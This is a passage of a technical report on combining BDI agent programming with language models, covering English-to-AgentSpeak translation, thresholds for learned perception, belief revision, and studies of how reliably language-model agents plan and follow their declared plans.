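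ChatBDI does not yet let users teach an agent new plans in English, though Gatti and colleagues intend to add this. The receptionist could use it to tell the post robot that the lab is closed or to request a delivery, but not to explain how to get through a locked door.

### How often is the translation right?

Gatti and colleagues wrote 229 test sentences for ten kinds of application, from banking to house building. They ran these through several small language models on a laptop, using different temperature settings.

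| Step | Average accuracy | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Find the closest item in the vocabulary | 82.9% | 87.3% |
| Identify the speech act | 63.6% | over 90% |
| Produce exactly the right content | 25.2% | 45% |

On average, the speech act and the content were both right in only 17.5% of cases. The accuracy of the whole process would be even lower, because the test of the third step supplied vocabulary items of the correct type. A full translation took 10.7 seconds on average. Larger models, which were not tested, would probably do better.

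Gatti and colleagues mention that some content was wrong only in its capital letters and quotation marks. Ordinary software could often correct these errors, but an uncorrected capital letter can turn a name into a variable. For example, a question about bids for flights from `paris` would match bids for flights from any city if it were written with `Paris`.

Other errors came from the phrasing. The model classified one question containing the word "tell" as a statement. The test covered only statements (`tell`) and two kinds of question, so it did not measure how often a model mistakes a remark for an order, which is probably the most dangerous confusion.

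Gatti and colleagues compare ChatBDI with Dial4JaCa, which connects Jason agents to a conventional chatbot and needs training examples for each application. ChatBDI needs none but gives its designers less control, and they concede that Dial4JaCa is more dependable in specialised settings such as allocating hospital beds. Gatti (2026), in *Raise BDI Agents, First Steps*, plans to let users enter a virtual world alongside the agents, and considers handling everything users might say or do there an open challenge.

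### English inside a plan rule

A programmer can also write an ordinary plan rule and put an English instruction in its body. *astra-langchain4j* (Collier, Beaumont and Ciortea, 2026) describes a library for this in ASTRA, a language similar to AgentSpeak. The programmer writes a prompt with blanks, and the library fills them in from the agent's beliefs. For example, it turns `on(a, b)` into a sentence saying that block a is on top of block b. A second template extracts the values the agent needs from the language model's answer.

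Connecting the model took only a few lines of code, but its answers were often poor. In one experiment, a rule queried the model for the next move in noughts and crosses. The model consistently lost to a program that always took the first free square, and sometimes chose an occupied square.

Collier and colleagues then had the model judge each proposed move before playing it. This didn't help, because the model sometimes rejected moves that would have stopped the opponent from winning, and at times it rejected every available move and got stuck in a loop. A third version first checked whether the position could be lost and then chose one of two prompts. It beat the simple program consistently for a while, but it started losing again when they ran the same code on a later day.

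The model was also asked for a sequence of moves to stack blocks. It produced a working plan for a tower of blocks a, b and c, but when asked for a tower of b, a and d, it returned much the same plan.

Most of these experiments used GPT-4o mini or Gemini 1.5 Flash, two small models from 2024, so the lost games are weak evidence about current models. The difficulty of writing prompts is a more general problem. Collier and colleagues call prompting "a dark art" in which small changes can greatly affect the results. Someone writing an instruction in English can't work out its effect from the language's rules, as they could in AgentSpeak. They have to test it more than once, because the same model won one day and lost the next.

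### Which mistakes can the agent detect?

The main benefit of these systems should be that writing and correcting an agent's knowledge becomes cheaper. This is plausible, but none of the three projects measured how quickly or accurately people without programming experience could do it. In return, the agent may now misinterpret a perfectly good instruction. Whether it can detect this depends on the kind of mistake:

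| Mistake | Example | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| The request is unlike anything the agent knows | a question to the post robot about lunch | ChatBDI's similarity threshold |
| The content is malformed | a missing bracket | the parser |
| The goal has no plan rule | `achieve` with `fly(lab)` | the interpreter's search for relevant rules |
| The inference model misses a match | NatBDI does not recognise that it is in the kitchen | the absence of an applicable rule, though not the reason for it |
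| The answer is impossible | an occupied square or a room that doesn't exist | a comparison with the agent's beliefs, if the programmer included one |
| The inference model accepts a false match | the lab's opening hours count as "unlocked" | at best, the failure of a later action |
| The translation is valid but means something else | "Don't take parcel 7 to the lab" becomes `achieve` with `deliver(p7, lab)` | the person who gave the instruction |

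The first five can lead to an error message or a request for help. The last two are harder because the agent has a properly formed belief or goal and a rule that seems to fit. If the robot delivers parcel 7 against the sender's wishes, the interpreter will record a success.

ChatBDI could reduce this risk by translating each order back into English and asking the person to confirm it before the agent adopts the goal. The sender would then see that the robot was about to deliver the parcel. This adds a step to every order, and it works only if the translation back into English is accurate. If the model restored the missing "don't" in that translation, the sender would see the order she meant to give and unknowingly confirm the opposite one.

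## How do learned perception modules turn raw input into beliefs?

The post robot drove into the glass door because its image-processing code never produced the belief that the door was closed. Its plan rules worked as written. A neural network trained on photographs of doors would probably miss fewer closed doors, but it returns a score instead of a yes or no. For a picture of the lab door, it might return 0.7 for "closed". The context condition of r5 contains `not closed(Place)`, which is either true or false, so some software has to determine whether a score of 0.7 puts `closed(Place)` in the belief base.

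Some robots can work without a learned perception module. At the EMAS workshop in 2026, Parmoun and Esfandiari presented a real mail robot, programmed in Jason, for the tunnels of Carleton University. It uses a laser scanner and a network of Bluetooth beacons. However, laser scanners can miss glass, and neither device can read a note on a door.

Little research covers how learned perception should feed into an agent's reasoning. Of the 98 papers in the survey by Agiollo and Omicini, 81 deal with representing beliefs, planning, or both. Only eight deal with sensing and seven with belief revision, which is how an agent updates its beliefs when new information conflicts with them. The survey leaves out general computer vision, so these counts don't measure how well machines recognise objects. Agiollo and Omicini attribute the low count partly to the historical separation between agent research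 and machine learning research. Some of the most developed methods therefore come from robot planning.

### Where to set the threshold

The simplest solution is a threshold. If the score is above it, the software adds `closed(lab)` to the agent's beliefs, and otherwise it adds nothing.

Suppose the post robot's module has been tried on 200 closed doors and 800 open ones. If it misses a closed door, the robot drives into it, and somebody spends 20 minutes sorting this out. If it reports an open door as closed, the robot rings needlessly and loses one minute. With invented but realistic numbers, the choice of threshold looks like this:

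| Threshold | Closed doors missed | False alarms | Total time lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 60 | 4 | 1,204 minutes |
| 0.6 | 20 | 24 | 424 minutes |
| 0.3 | 6 | 96 | 216 minutes |
| 0.1 | 1 | 280 | 300 minutes |

Lowering the threshold always means fewer missed doors but more false alarms. Of these four values, 0.3 is the best, but 0.1 would be best if a collision delayed the agent by 100 minutes instead of 20. The right threshold therefore depends on what the agent will do with the belief, which the people who trained the network may not know.

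If the score were a true probability, the best threshold would follow from the costs alone. Treating a door as closed is worthwhile when the expected cost of a collision is greater than that of a needless ring:

```
score × 20 > (1 - score) × 1
score > 1/21, or about 0.05
```

This contradicts the table, where 0.3 is better than 0.1. The two disagree because these scores are not calibrated. If a module is calibrated, about 20% of the doors it scores at 0.2 are closed. In the table, only five of the 189 doors with scores between 0.1 and 0.3 (under 3%) are closed. Agiollo and Omicini warn that neural networks can be unreliable or overconfident, so a designer should choose the threshold by testing the module on real doors.

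### A car that slows down before a collision

*A Dual-System Neuro-Symbolic Framework with Accident Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (Wang, Amado and Cardoso, EMAS workshop, 2026) uses a threshold to warn a BDI agent of likely collisions. It extends a system from *ML-MAS* (Al Shukairi and Cardoso, 2023), in which neural networks drive a simulated car in routine traffic and a Jason agent takes over in exceptional situations. The older agent reacted to obstacles only when they were in a fixed zone ahead of the car, which could leave too little room to brake at high speed.

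The new component is a network that estimates the risk of a collision from how the gaps between vehicles change. The software computes each gap by taking the distance between the centres of two vehicles and subtracting the part that lies inside them. For two cars that are each four metres long and two metres wide, the gap is 10 − 2 − 2 = 6 metres if one is directly behind the other and their centres are ten metres apart. If they are side by side with their centres three metres apart, the gap is 3 − 1 − 1 = 1 metre.

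During driving, the network scores the two nearest vehicles, using six observations of each taken half a second apart. If the higher score exceeds 0.6, the software adds an alert to the Jason agent's beliefs. In the notation of the post robot, the rule that uses it is roughly:

```
+!drive : collision_alert & driving_fast
    <- slow_down; !drive.
```

A programmer who wants to know why the car slowed down can find the alert among its beliefs, but not the reason the network's score was above 0.6.

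Wang and colleagues first tested the system on three routes in one simulated town. The table gives averages over five runs. The driving score runs from 0 to 100.

| Version | Driving score | Pedestrian collisions | Vehicle collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural networks only | 43 | 0.020 | 0.018 |
| With the older BDI agent | 56 | 0.018 | 0.008 |
| With a rule to slow down at high speed | 78.1 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
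| With the same rule, but only after an alert | 99 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

The rule to slow down eliminated collisions on these routes even without the alert, but with the alert the BDI agent intervened less often. On the first route, for example, it intervened in 3.3% of simulation frames instead of 7.1%.

On the full benchmark, which has many more routes, the new system's score dropped from 99 to 48.5, compared with 42.6 for the older system. The new system hit no pedestrians and fewer vehicles than the older one, but it hit more fixed objects, got into more traffic jams, and completed slightly less of its routes. These figures come from the best of three runs for each system. The comparison also leaves out the version that slows down without an alert, so the improvement may have come mostly from driving more slowly.

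The study also didn't test perception, because the simulator supplied the position and dimensions of every vehicle. A real car would have to estimate these from its cameras and other sensors.

### When the score hovers around the threshold

While training the network, Wang and colleagues noticed that small changes in scores near the threshold moved cases from one class to the other, although the ranking of cases by risk was stable. In a running agent, successive scores of 0.59, 0.61 and 0.58 would make a belief appear and then disappear.

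A belief that repeatedly disappears and returns is a particular nuisance in a BDI agent because every new belief posts an event. If the battery sensor caused this, r7 would start a new intention to charge each time `battery(low)` returned. Wang and colleagues avoid the problem by keeping the alert active for as long as the car needs to brake. A car travelling at 15 metres per second and decelerating at 5 metres per second squared would need three seconds. Another common solution is to use two thresholds, for instance adding the belief above 0.6 and removing it only below 0.4.

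The software can also pass the confidence score to the agent and let it decide whether to trust the estimate. *An ML-BDI Reasoner to Support Crime Investigation in Digital Forensics* (Deconto, Teixeira and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this for investigators who need to know how many people were in a room. The evidence comes from sensors in a smart building, some of which may have failed. A classifier estimates the number of people and sends the estimate and a confidence score to a Jason agent. The agent accepts the estimate if the confidence is high, and applies rules to the sensor data or declines to answer if it is low. The agent records the plan it used, the confidence score and the state of the sensors so that someone can review the decision.

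In ten test runs, the agent stepped in about 216 times per run and was right in about 164 of these cases. Deconto and colleagues call these corrections, but the classifier made only about 100 errors per run, so the classifier must already have been right in many of these cases. They do not report how often the agent replaced a correct estimate with a wrong one, so the overall benefit is hard to judge.

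### Known true, known false or unknown

With a threshold, the agent has no belief `closed(lab)` either when the door is clearly open or when the camera can't see it. In both cases, r5 applies and the robot drives on.

Zhao, McClinton and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing is Believing*, give each statement three possible values. Their system asks a vision-language model, which is a language model that also accepts images, whether a statement such as "the drawer is empty" is known to be true, known to be false or unknown. The software stores the answer as two ordinary yes-or-no facts:

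| Value | `known_empty(drawer)` | `known_not_empty(drawer)` |
|---|---|---|
| Known true | yes | no |
| Known false | no | yes |
| Unknown | no | no |

This lets a classical planner plan how to gather information. Looking into a drawer, for example, has the precondition that both facts are "no", so the planner never schedules it when the answer is already known.

The planner also needs a description of what each action changes, but nobody can say in advance what the robot will see in the drawer. Zhao and colleagues therefore split each action whose result is unknown into two, one with the result "empty" and one with the result "not empty". The planner can use either version, so if the goal is an empty drawer, it plans for the robot to open the drawer and find nothing. When the robot finds a blue block instead, the software updates its beliefs and makes a new plan that includes removing the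 block.

They tested the system on tasks built from real photographs, running each task ten times. In one task the robot must clear out a drawer. In another it must find sealed boxes, weigh them and throw away the empty ones, which takes at least 14 steps. The other systems in the table also used GPT-4o, and had a language model write the plan.

| System | Move visible cups | Clear the drawer | Weigh the boxes |
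|---|---|---|---|
| Model plans directly from images | 30% | 0% | 0% |
| Model describes the images, then plans | 100% | 10% | 0% |
| Model labels facts true or false, then plans | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Three values and a classical planner | 100% | 80% | 70% |

The differences on the last two tasks are too large to be chance, even with ten runs. But none of the competing systems combined true-or-false labels with a classical planner, so the experiment can't show how much of the gain came from the value "unknown" and how much from better planning. Even when the robot managed to clear the drawer, it took roughly two and a half times as many steps as necessary.

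Zhao and colleagues also had Spot, a four-legged robot with six cameras, inspect three cups on two tables. It couldn't tell from the front whether a cup was empty, so it had to walk up and look in from above. They give no success rate for this demonstration.

The main weakness is that the planning model assumes every observation is correct. Once a statement is known to be true or false, it never becomes unknown again. If the vision-language model wrongly reports that a cup is empty, a later image may happen to correct the mistake, but the planner will not send the robot to check, because it can plan to look only when the answer is unknown.

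### A probability for every fact

*Bridging Learned Visual Perception and Symbolic Belief-Space Planning via Probabilistic Grounding* (Azran, Navat and Keren, 2026) presents RoVLaP, a system that keeps the uncertainty as a number. RoVLaP asks a vision-language model a separate question about each fact, such as "Is the cabinet currently open?", and allows three answers, meaning true, false and "not enough information".

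The software doesn't wait for the model to pick an answer. It reads off the probability of each one and calculates:

```
p = P(true) / (P(true) + P(false))
```

If the probabilities are 0.56 for true, 0.24 for false and 0.20 for not enough information, p is 0.56 / (0.56 + 0.24) = 0.7. If "not enough information" is the most likely answer, the software sets p to 0.5. Azran and colleagues added this answer option because vision-language models mostly learn from questions whose answers are visible in the image, so their probabilities for hidden objects are unreliable.

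This reintroduces a kind of threshold. With probabilities of 0.41, 0.19 and 0.40, p is 0.68. If the first and last change by 0.01, to 0.40 and 0.41, p drops to 0.5.

### Combining two views

Suppose one picture gives a probability of 0.7 that the lab door is closed and a second gives 0.6. The combined probability depends on whether the second picture counts as new evidence. It is easiest to calculate with odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false:

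```
odds for 0.7 = 0.7 / 0.3 = 2.33
odds for 0.6 = 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.50

independent evidence:   2.33 × 1.50       = 3.50   probability 0.78
equal weights of 1/2:   √(2.33 × 1.50)    = 1.87   probability 0.65
```

If the pictures are independent, each is further evidence that the door is closed, so the result is higher than either number. With equal weights that sum to one, the result is a kind of average and lies between the two numbers.

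Azran and colleagues call their method logarithmic opinion pooling, a term that often refers to the weighted version, but their formula adds the logarithms of the odds without weights, which is the same as multiplying the odds. Starting from 0.5, RoVLaP would therefore arrive at 0.78. A picture with p = 0.5 has odds of one and changes nothing, which is desirable when the picture doesn't show the door.

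Multiplying is correct only if the model's errors on different pictures are independent. If the robot stands still and takes ten nearly identical pictures, each with a probability of 0.6, the formula gives 0.98, while the weighted version stays at 0.6. If a reflection in the glass caused an error on the first picture, it will probably cause one on the other nine too.

RoVLaP includes a proof that taking repeated pictures eventually produces a plan that works. The proof assumes that the scene doesn't change and that, whenever a fact is visible, the model favours the right answer by at least a fixed margin. For example, suppose there are 20 facts, each visible in at least half of the pictures, and the model always gives the right answer a probability of at least 0.6. If the plan has to cover 80% of the probability, 16 pictures are enough. The proof doesn't apply when the model is consistently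 wrong about a fact, because each new picture then increases confidence in the wrong answer.

### Plans that work either way

The system then has to plan without knowing exactly which facts are true. Suppose the probability that the lab door is closed is 0.3, and the probability that the post robot is carrying parcel 7 is 0.9. If these are independent, there are four possible states:

| Door | Parcel | Probability |
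|---|---|---|
| open | on the tray | 0.63 |
| closed | on the tray | 0.27 |
| open | missing | 0.07 |
| closed | missing | 0.03 |

RoVLaP selects states from most to least likely until their combined probability reaches a threshold set by the user. With a threshold of 0.85, it would select the first two, which add up to 0.90. It then looks for a conformant plan, a single sequence of actions that works from every selected state. Such a plan could assume that the parcel is there but would have to work whether or not the door was closed.

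In one of Azran and colleagues' tests, a robot has to put a bowl in the sink, but the bowl is hidden in a closed cabinet. RoVLaP's plan opens the cabinet first, which helps if the bowl is inside and otherwise does no harm. In another test, an object behind the gripper makes it look as if the robot is holding a book. Under the plan, the robot first puts down on the shelf whatever it may be holding, then fetches the book and puts it there. If the robot was already holding the book, it picks it up again unnecessarily, but the task still succeeds.

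All the systems in the experiments used GPT-4.1 in a simulated home. One had the model write the plan directly, and another had it supply true-or-false facts to a classical planner.

| Length of task | Model writes the plan | True-or-false facts | RoVLaP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 20.0% | 40.0% | 86.7% |
| Medium | 7.1% | 21.4% | 57.1% |
| Long | 33.3% | 0.0% | 66.7% |

The comparison with true-or-false facts is more informative than Zhao and colleagues' comparison because both systems use symbolic planners. RoVLaP also needed fewer planning calls (1.9 instead of 10.3 on the long tasks). But its first plan was no more likely to be valid than the other system's on medium and long tasks. Its advantage on those tasks must therefore have come after the first plan, but the experiment doesn't separate the effect of pooling several pictures from that of planning for several states.

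Judging from the percentages, there were about 15 short, 14 medium and nine long runs, so the difference between 33% and 67% on the long tasks could easily be due to chance. Azran and colleagues also left out the types of task on which RoVLaP's planning software sometimes ran without returning an answer. This is reasonable for a study of perception, but anyone using the system in a home would have to deal with those tasks too. The system also has to ask the model one question per fact for every picture, and these questions take up most of the running time.

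### What would a BDI agent have to add?

RoVLaP and Zhao and colleagues' system are planners, not BDI agents. They compute each plan from an action model and have no plan library or separate intentions. A BDI agent could use the same perception methods, but its programmer would have to write plan rules that handle uncertainty.

Jason can already represent three values, because it lets a programmer write `~closed(lab)` for "the lab is known not to be closed". Two new rules could then replace r5:

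```
@r9  +!at(Place) : not at(Place) & ~closed(Place)
     <- step_towards(Place); !at(Place).

@r10 +!at(Place) : not at(Place) & not closed(Place)
                   & not ~closed(Place)
     <- inspect_door(Place); !at(Place).
```

The robot now moves on only if it knows the door is open. If it doesn't know, it first drives up to the door and takes a picture. The programmer has to supply the action `inspect_door` for this and limit the number of attempts, since r10 will keep applying if every picture is unclear. Silva and colleagues similarly made moving the camera part of a BDI agent's reasoning cycle. Their work is among the eight papers on sensing in Agiollo and Omicini's survey.

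Storing probabilities requires more changes to the agent software. The agent could store a belief such as `p_closed(lab, 0.78)`, meaning that the lab door is closed with probability 0.78. Each plan rule could then set its own threshold, chosen by a programmer who knows how serious a mistake would be. Driving through the door might require a value below 0.05, while ringing the bell might require only a value above 0.3. But the probability changes with almost every picture, and each change would post an event. At ten pictures per second, the agent would have to process about ten events per second for a single door, so the software should report only changes that matter.

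The agent could also call one of these planners when no rule applies, as Xu and colleagues proposed for classical planning. It would then have to give the planner its uncertainty as well as its beliefs. Classical planners normally treat any fact missing from the starting state as false, so a planner that received only the agent's ordinary beliefs would assume that an unseen door was open.

RoVLaP's rules for replanning would suit a BDI agent well. A vision-language model's answers can change drastically from one picture to the next, so RoVLaP replans only under certain conditions rather than after every surprising picture. It replans when the pooled evidence makes the plan unlikely to work, when the next action might be impossible in one of the states it planned for, or when the plan has run out without reaching the goal. This is close to what Bratman and his colleagues wanted from intentions,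 which should be stable but open to revision when new information arrives.

### When a new percept contradicts an old belief

Suppose a receptionist tells the robot in the morning that the lab is open, and the agent stores the belief `open(lab)`. In the evening, the camera module reports `closed(lab)`. Jason automatically deletes only beliefs that came from perception, and it does not treat `open` and `closed` as opposites. The agent therefore keeps both beliefs, and rules that depend on either can apply.

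In the standard design of a BDI agent, a belief revision function should prevent this. It takes the new percepts and the existing beliefs and returns a set of beliefs without contradictions. Deleting `open(lab)` is easy, but the agent may also have concluded from the open door that a technician was in the lab, and stored that as a belief. If someone has closed the door since the morning, the technician could still be inside, but if the receptionist was mistaken and the door was never open, the agent has lost its only reason for believing that anyone is there. To handle this properly, the agent needs a record of which beliefs depend on which others.

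The best-known theory of belief revision is AGM, named after Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson. Roughly, it requires an agent to accept new information, keep its beliefs consistent and give up no more old beliefs than necessary. Some agents are designed to follow these rules, including those in SPEAR, a system for checking blockchain programs. Chebolu, Mallick and Rana presented SPEAR at the same EMAS workshop.

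Always accepting new information from a learned module is risky, because one false detection can remove a correct belief. Pooling is more cautious. If a robot's probability that a door is closed is 0.95 and a new picture gives 0.2, the formula of Azran and colleagues lowers it to 0.83. A second such picture lowers it to 0.54 and a third to 0.23. This helps if the first contrary picture was misleading, but if someone has just opened the door, the robot needs three pictures before it considers the door more likely open than closed. The delay grows with the amount of old evidence. After 20 pictures at 0.8, it takes another 20 at 0.2 to return to 0.5. A robot in a busy building would need to give old pictures less weight.

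Most of the seven papers on belief revision in Agiollo and Omicini's survey convert sensor data into beliefs without resolving conflicts. Agiollo and Omicini suggest that a neural network could quickly pick out beliefs that are likely to conflict, and that symbolic software could then check the result. This might help an agent with thousands of beliefs. For the post robot, one more rule is enough:

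```
@r11 +closed(Place) : open(Place)
     <- -open(Place).
```

When the agent comes to believe that a door is closed, this rule deletes the belief that it is open. The rule always gives the camera priority over the receptionist, so a single false detection would erase what she told the robot, and she would have to repeat it.

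## How reliable are plans from language models, and does the BDI structure help?

Even if the post robot's beliefs are all correct and it has understood the request, it can still fail if a language model wrote its plan and the plan is wrong. The grid tests of Ciatto and colleagues all used the same task, so they are weak evidence of how often such plans work in general.

The effect of the BDI agent around the model has to be judged separately from the quality of the model's plans, because explicit goals and intentions might not repair a poor plan or improve a good one.

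### Plans checked against hidden rules

*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu et al., October 2026) reported a much broader test, with 50 tasks described in ordinary English and a hidden formal action model for each. Software used the hidden model to check whether every proposed action was possible and whether the plan reached the goal.

The tasks include stacking blocks, sending packages by truck and aeroplane, and assigning patients to hospital beds. In some tasks, actions have side effects. Discharging a patient, for instance, leaves a dirty bed, so a plan can't simply put the next patient in it. Ten of the tasks are impossible, such as delivering a package in a city that has no truck.

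In each of 1,200 attempts, a language model had to write the whole plan in advance or declare the task impossible. The researchers compared six ways of prompting it. The simplest was a direct request, and the others had the model reason step by step first, sketch subgoals, list the constraints, criticise its own draft, or search through several partial plans.

In another 600 attempts, the model acted step by step and could check the current state at any point, within a limit on the number of steps. An impossible action ended the attempt. The attempts used three agent designs. ReAct, the most common design for language-model agents, alternates between reasoning and acting. Reflexion adds notes about malformed commands, and the third design has the same model review each action before the agent performs it.

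The table gives success rates on the 40 solvable tasks. The last column counts how often each model recognised an impossible task across all nine set-ups.

| Model | Direct request | Best when planning beforehand | Best when acting step by step | Impossible tasks recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 57.5% | 77.5% | 40.0% | 14 of 90 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 45.0% | 65.0% | 32.5% | 13 of 90 |
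| GPT-4o mini | 12.5% | 27.5% | 7.5% | 4 of 90 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 25.0% | 25.0% | 12.5% | 1 of 90 |

The choice of model mattered more than the prompt. Averaged over the prompts, the models' success rates when planning beforehand ranged from 17% to 61%. Searching through partial plans used about 22 times as many tokens as a direct request and did worse with three of the four models. Step-by-step reasoning gave GPT-4o its best result, but no prompt achieved the gain of at least 25 percentage points needed for statistical significance with 40 tasks and so many comparisons.

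Of the plans that failed, 89% contained an action that was impossible when it came up. Plans that could be carried out in full but missed the goal were much rarer. This is fairly good news for someone building an agent, because software with a correct action model can detect an impossible action before the agent tries it.

### Why acting should never be harder

An agent that acts step by step can also do everything a planner does beforehand. In this test, it needed only four requests to get the overview, the list of objects, the rules for each action and the current state, and it could then work out a complete plan, carry it out and report that it had finished. A ten-action plan would take 4 + 10 + 1 = 15 steps, and the limit was 30 for a task whose shortest plan had ten actions. Every successful plan the models wrote beforehand would have fitted within the limit.

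Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues prove that the best possible agent does at least as well when acting as when planning beforehand. Yet all four models did worse when acting. GPT-4o's best result fell from 31 solved tasks when planning beforehand to 16 when acting.

Only 7.3% of the agents' actions followed a fresh check of the state, although the instructions advised them to check when unsure. But this can't be the whole explanation, since a model that plans beforehand never checks the state at all. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues think it more likely that the agents committed to one action at a time before they had a complete plan. Having the model review each action didn't help, because it had the same history to work from and couldn't inspect the state. The reviews mainly used up steps, and 15% of the attempts at solvable tasks ran out of steps.

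This result supports a division of labour that BDI agents already use, in which the model writes a plan and an interpreter carries it out. The interpreter also tests each rule's context condition, so the timing of these checks does not depend on the model. This helps little if the model wrote the condition incorrectly.

The comparison also favors advance planning more than many real tasks would. Nothing in these tasks was hidden or changed by itself, whereas the robot on the grid had to start moving before it could find out where home was. The tests were also stricter than Jason in one way. They ended an attempt at the first impossible action, but a Jason programmer can write a rule for recovering, so an agent that can recover from its mistakes might well do better than 40%.

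### When a goal is hopeless

The models recognised that a task was impossible in 32 of 360 attempts (8.9%). This rate overstates their general ability, because 13 of the 22 successes when planning in advance came from a single task, in which a robot had no gripper available to pick anything up. Agents acting step by step usually kept working on an impossible task until they tried an action that was impossible.

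Models declared a task impossible 33 times and were right 32 times. The one false alarm came from 1,440 attempts at solvable tasks. However, the absence of such a declaration was almost no evidence that a task was solvable. Impossible tasks made up 20% of all attempts and 18.6% (328 of 1,767) of those in which the model raised no objection.

This matters for Rao and Georgeff's single-minded agent, which can drop a hopeless intention only if it comes to believe the goal is impossible. If the agent relied on one of these models for that belief, it would keep nearly all its hopeless intentions.

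For example, when the key card was missing from its hook, the classical planner could show that there was no way into the lab. A language model might easily send the robot to reception for a card that isn't there. A programmer who uses a language model should therefore also limit the number of attempts or the time the agent may spend on a goal. Such a limit frees the robot for the next parcel, although it doesn't show that the goal is impossible.

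### Would a newer model do better?

The four models date from 2024 and early 2025, and the strongest models of late 2026 are far more capable. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues also chose models without special training in long reasoning, because developers had designed the prompting methods for such models. The success rates are therefore a poor guide to what a current model would achieve. With a direct request, GPT-4o's success rate was 45 percentage points higher than GPT-4o mini's, so a much stronger model would very likely improve on GPT-4o.

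Newer models may not be as much better at recognising impossible tasks. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which o1-preview, an early reasoning model, recognised only 27% of impossible block-stacking tasks, and 2025 research in which training for reasoning made models worse at declining questions that have no answer. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues released their 50 tasks with the software that checks the answers, so anyone who wants to use a current model in an agent can test it on the same tasks.

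### The case for explicit goals and commitments

Agiollo and Omicini, like Ricci and colleagues, want to keep explicit beliefs, goals and intentions mainly because engineers use these concepts to design and understand agents. Lawton and colleagues also want to keep them, but are more concerned about long tasks, in which language models contradict their earlier output and lose track of their commitments.

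In *Architectures for Building Agentic AI*, Nowaczyk (2025) argues that reliability comes chiefly from how a system is put together. He says the language model may propose beliefs and draft plans, but other software should decide whether to adopt them. A BDI structure provides natural places for checks: when a goal becomes an intention, while the agent carries it out, and when an event might justify reconsidering it.

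Nowaczyk's main example is an agent that looks after electric vehicles. When a battery overheats, the language model suggests a cause and some steps to take. The software first tries the steps in a simulation. If the predicted risk is too high, it may reduce the vehicle's power, which is easy to undo. If a check fails, it leaves the vehicle alone and calls a person. The design is sensible, but he does not test it against a simpler one.

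Explicit beliefs also make it easier to correct an agent. Bădică, Bădică and colleagues (2025), in *Contemporary Agent Technology*, point out that telling a language model that a company has a new chief executive doesn't change what the model has learned. The model can use the new fact while it is in the prompt, but the next user won't benefit. If a receptionist tells a BDI robot that the lab now closes at four, the robot can store this as a belief, and every rule that depends on closing times will use it.

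In *Agentifying Agentic AI* (2025), Virginia and Frank Dignum reviewed the main areas of agent research and found that language-model agents mostly lacked the concepts developed there or used them superficially. This could be a serious loss, or the concepts may no longer be needed.

### The case against

The strongest reason to doubt that agents need explicit mental states is that language models now complete long tasks without them. METR, which evaluates AI systems, measures a task's length by how long it takes human experts. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) reports METR's 2025 finding that the length of tasks models complete half the time had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Models at the time almost always succeeded at tasks that take people under four minutes, but less than 10% of the time at tasks that take over four hours.

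Those figures are now out of date. At the same pace, the task length would have grown eightfold between March 2025 and December 2026, and the strongest models now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. That would be hard to explain if forgetting commitments were an unavoidable flaw of language models.

Hand-written BDI plan libraries also share a weakness with the expert systems of the 1980s. Bădică and colleagues recall that people could trace those systems' reasoning step by step, but the systems failed whenever a question fell outside their rules. Getting enough knowledge from experts into the rules was too laborious.

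However, METR's measure is based on a 50% success rate, which is impressive for a model but too low for a robot that delivers parcels. It also measures only whether the agent finished the task, while many defenders of explicit goals care about whether it followed the rules along the way and whether a person can find out why it acted as it did.

Language-model agents may already resemble BDI agents in some ways. Bădică and colleagues describe language-model agents that store past experiences, skills and plans outside the model. An agent that writes itself a to-do list has something like intentions. But a language model may not follow its list, whereas a BDI interpreter executes the steps of a plan in order.

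### Do agents follow the plans they announce?

Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, measured how often agents follow their declared plans. They had three language models declare a plan, then gave the plan to an ordinary ReAct agent using the same model. Software checked whether the agent had completed all the declared steps in order, allowing extra actions in between.

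The tasks came from four benchmarks, covering websites, software repair and a simulated household called ALFWorld. Agents kept to their plans in between 12% and 68% of runs, depending on the model and benchmark. Longer plans fared much worse, as these results from ALFWorld show:

| Model | 4–5 steps | 6–7 steps | 8–10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 36.7% | 21.4% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 36.5% | 9.5% | 1.2% |
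| Gemma-4-26B | 49.6% | 4.8% | 0.0% |

If every step were equally likely to fail, doubling a plan's length would square its success rate. The rates for plans of four or five steps would then imply roughly 13% to 25% for plans of eight to ten steps, but the actual rates are close to zero. The drop is still striking, even though longer plans probably belong to harder tasks and DeepSeek wrote only a few of them.

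An agent is sometimes right to depart from its plan. The post robot, for example, should interrupt a delivery when its battery runs low. The check by Oota and colleagues can't distinguish a sensible change of plan from a forgotten step.

They therefore also tested software that enforces the plan. The model picks one of four kinds of planning, and a separate program for that kind controls the order of execution. One program follows a fixed plan, one revises the plan after each step, one divides the task among helpers, and one tries several plans and keeps the best result. The software raised the success rate from 48% to 92% in ALFWorld and from 36% to 44% in software repair.

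This is the best evidence so far that agents benefit when something outside the model holds them to a plan. But the gain in ALFWorld probably overstates the value of commitment. The best method there tries several plans, so the agent may have succeeded partly because it had more than one chance. The post robot couldn't try several deliveries of parcel 7 and keep the best one.

Oota and colleagues also found that, for every combination of model and benchmark, always using the best single kind of planning worked better than letting the model choose. A programmer who knows the task may therefore do better to fix the kind of planning in advance, as BDI programmers generally do.

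### An airline's rules

In *LLM-Symbolic Systems*, a paper for the 2026 EMAS workshop, Winikoff looks at a different kind of failure, in which the agent breaks a rule it has been given. He began with an easy case, a search-and-rescue drone with a clear order of priorities, in which charging a low battery comes first and exploring comes last. He described six situations to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT 5.2 and asked what the drone should do next.

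GPT 5.2 gave a suitable answer in all six cases, and Claude did in five. In the other case, Claude had the drone stay with an injured person when it should have checked on someone it had just detected. Claude later listed the priorities correctly, which contradicted its decision.

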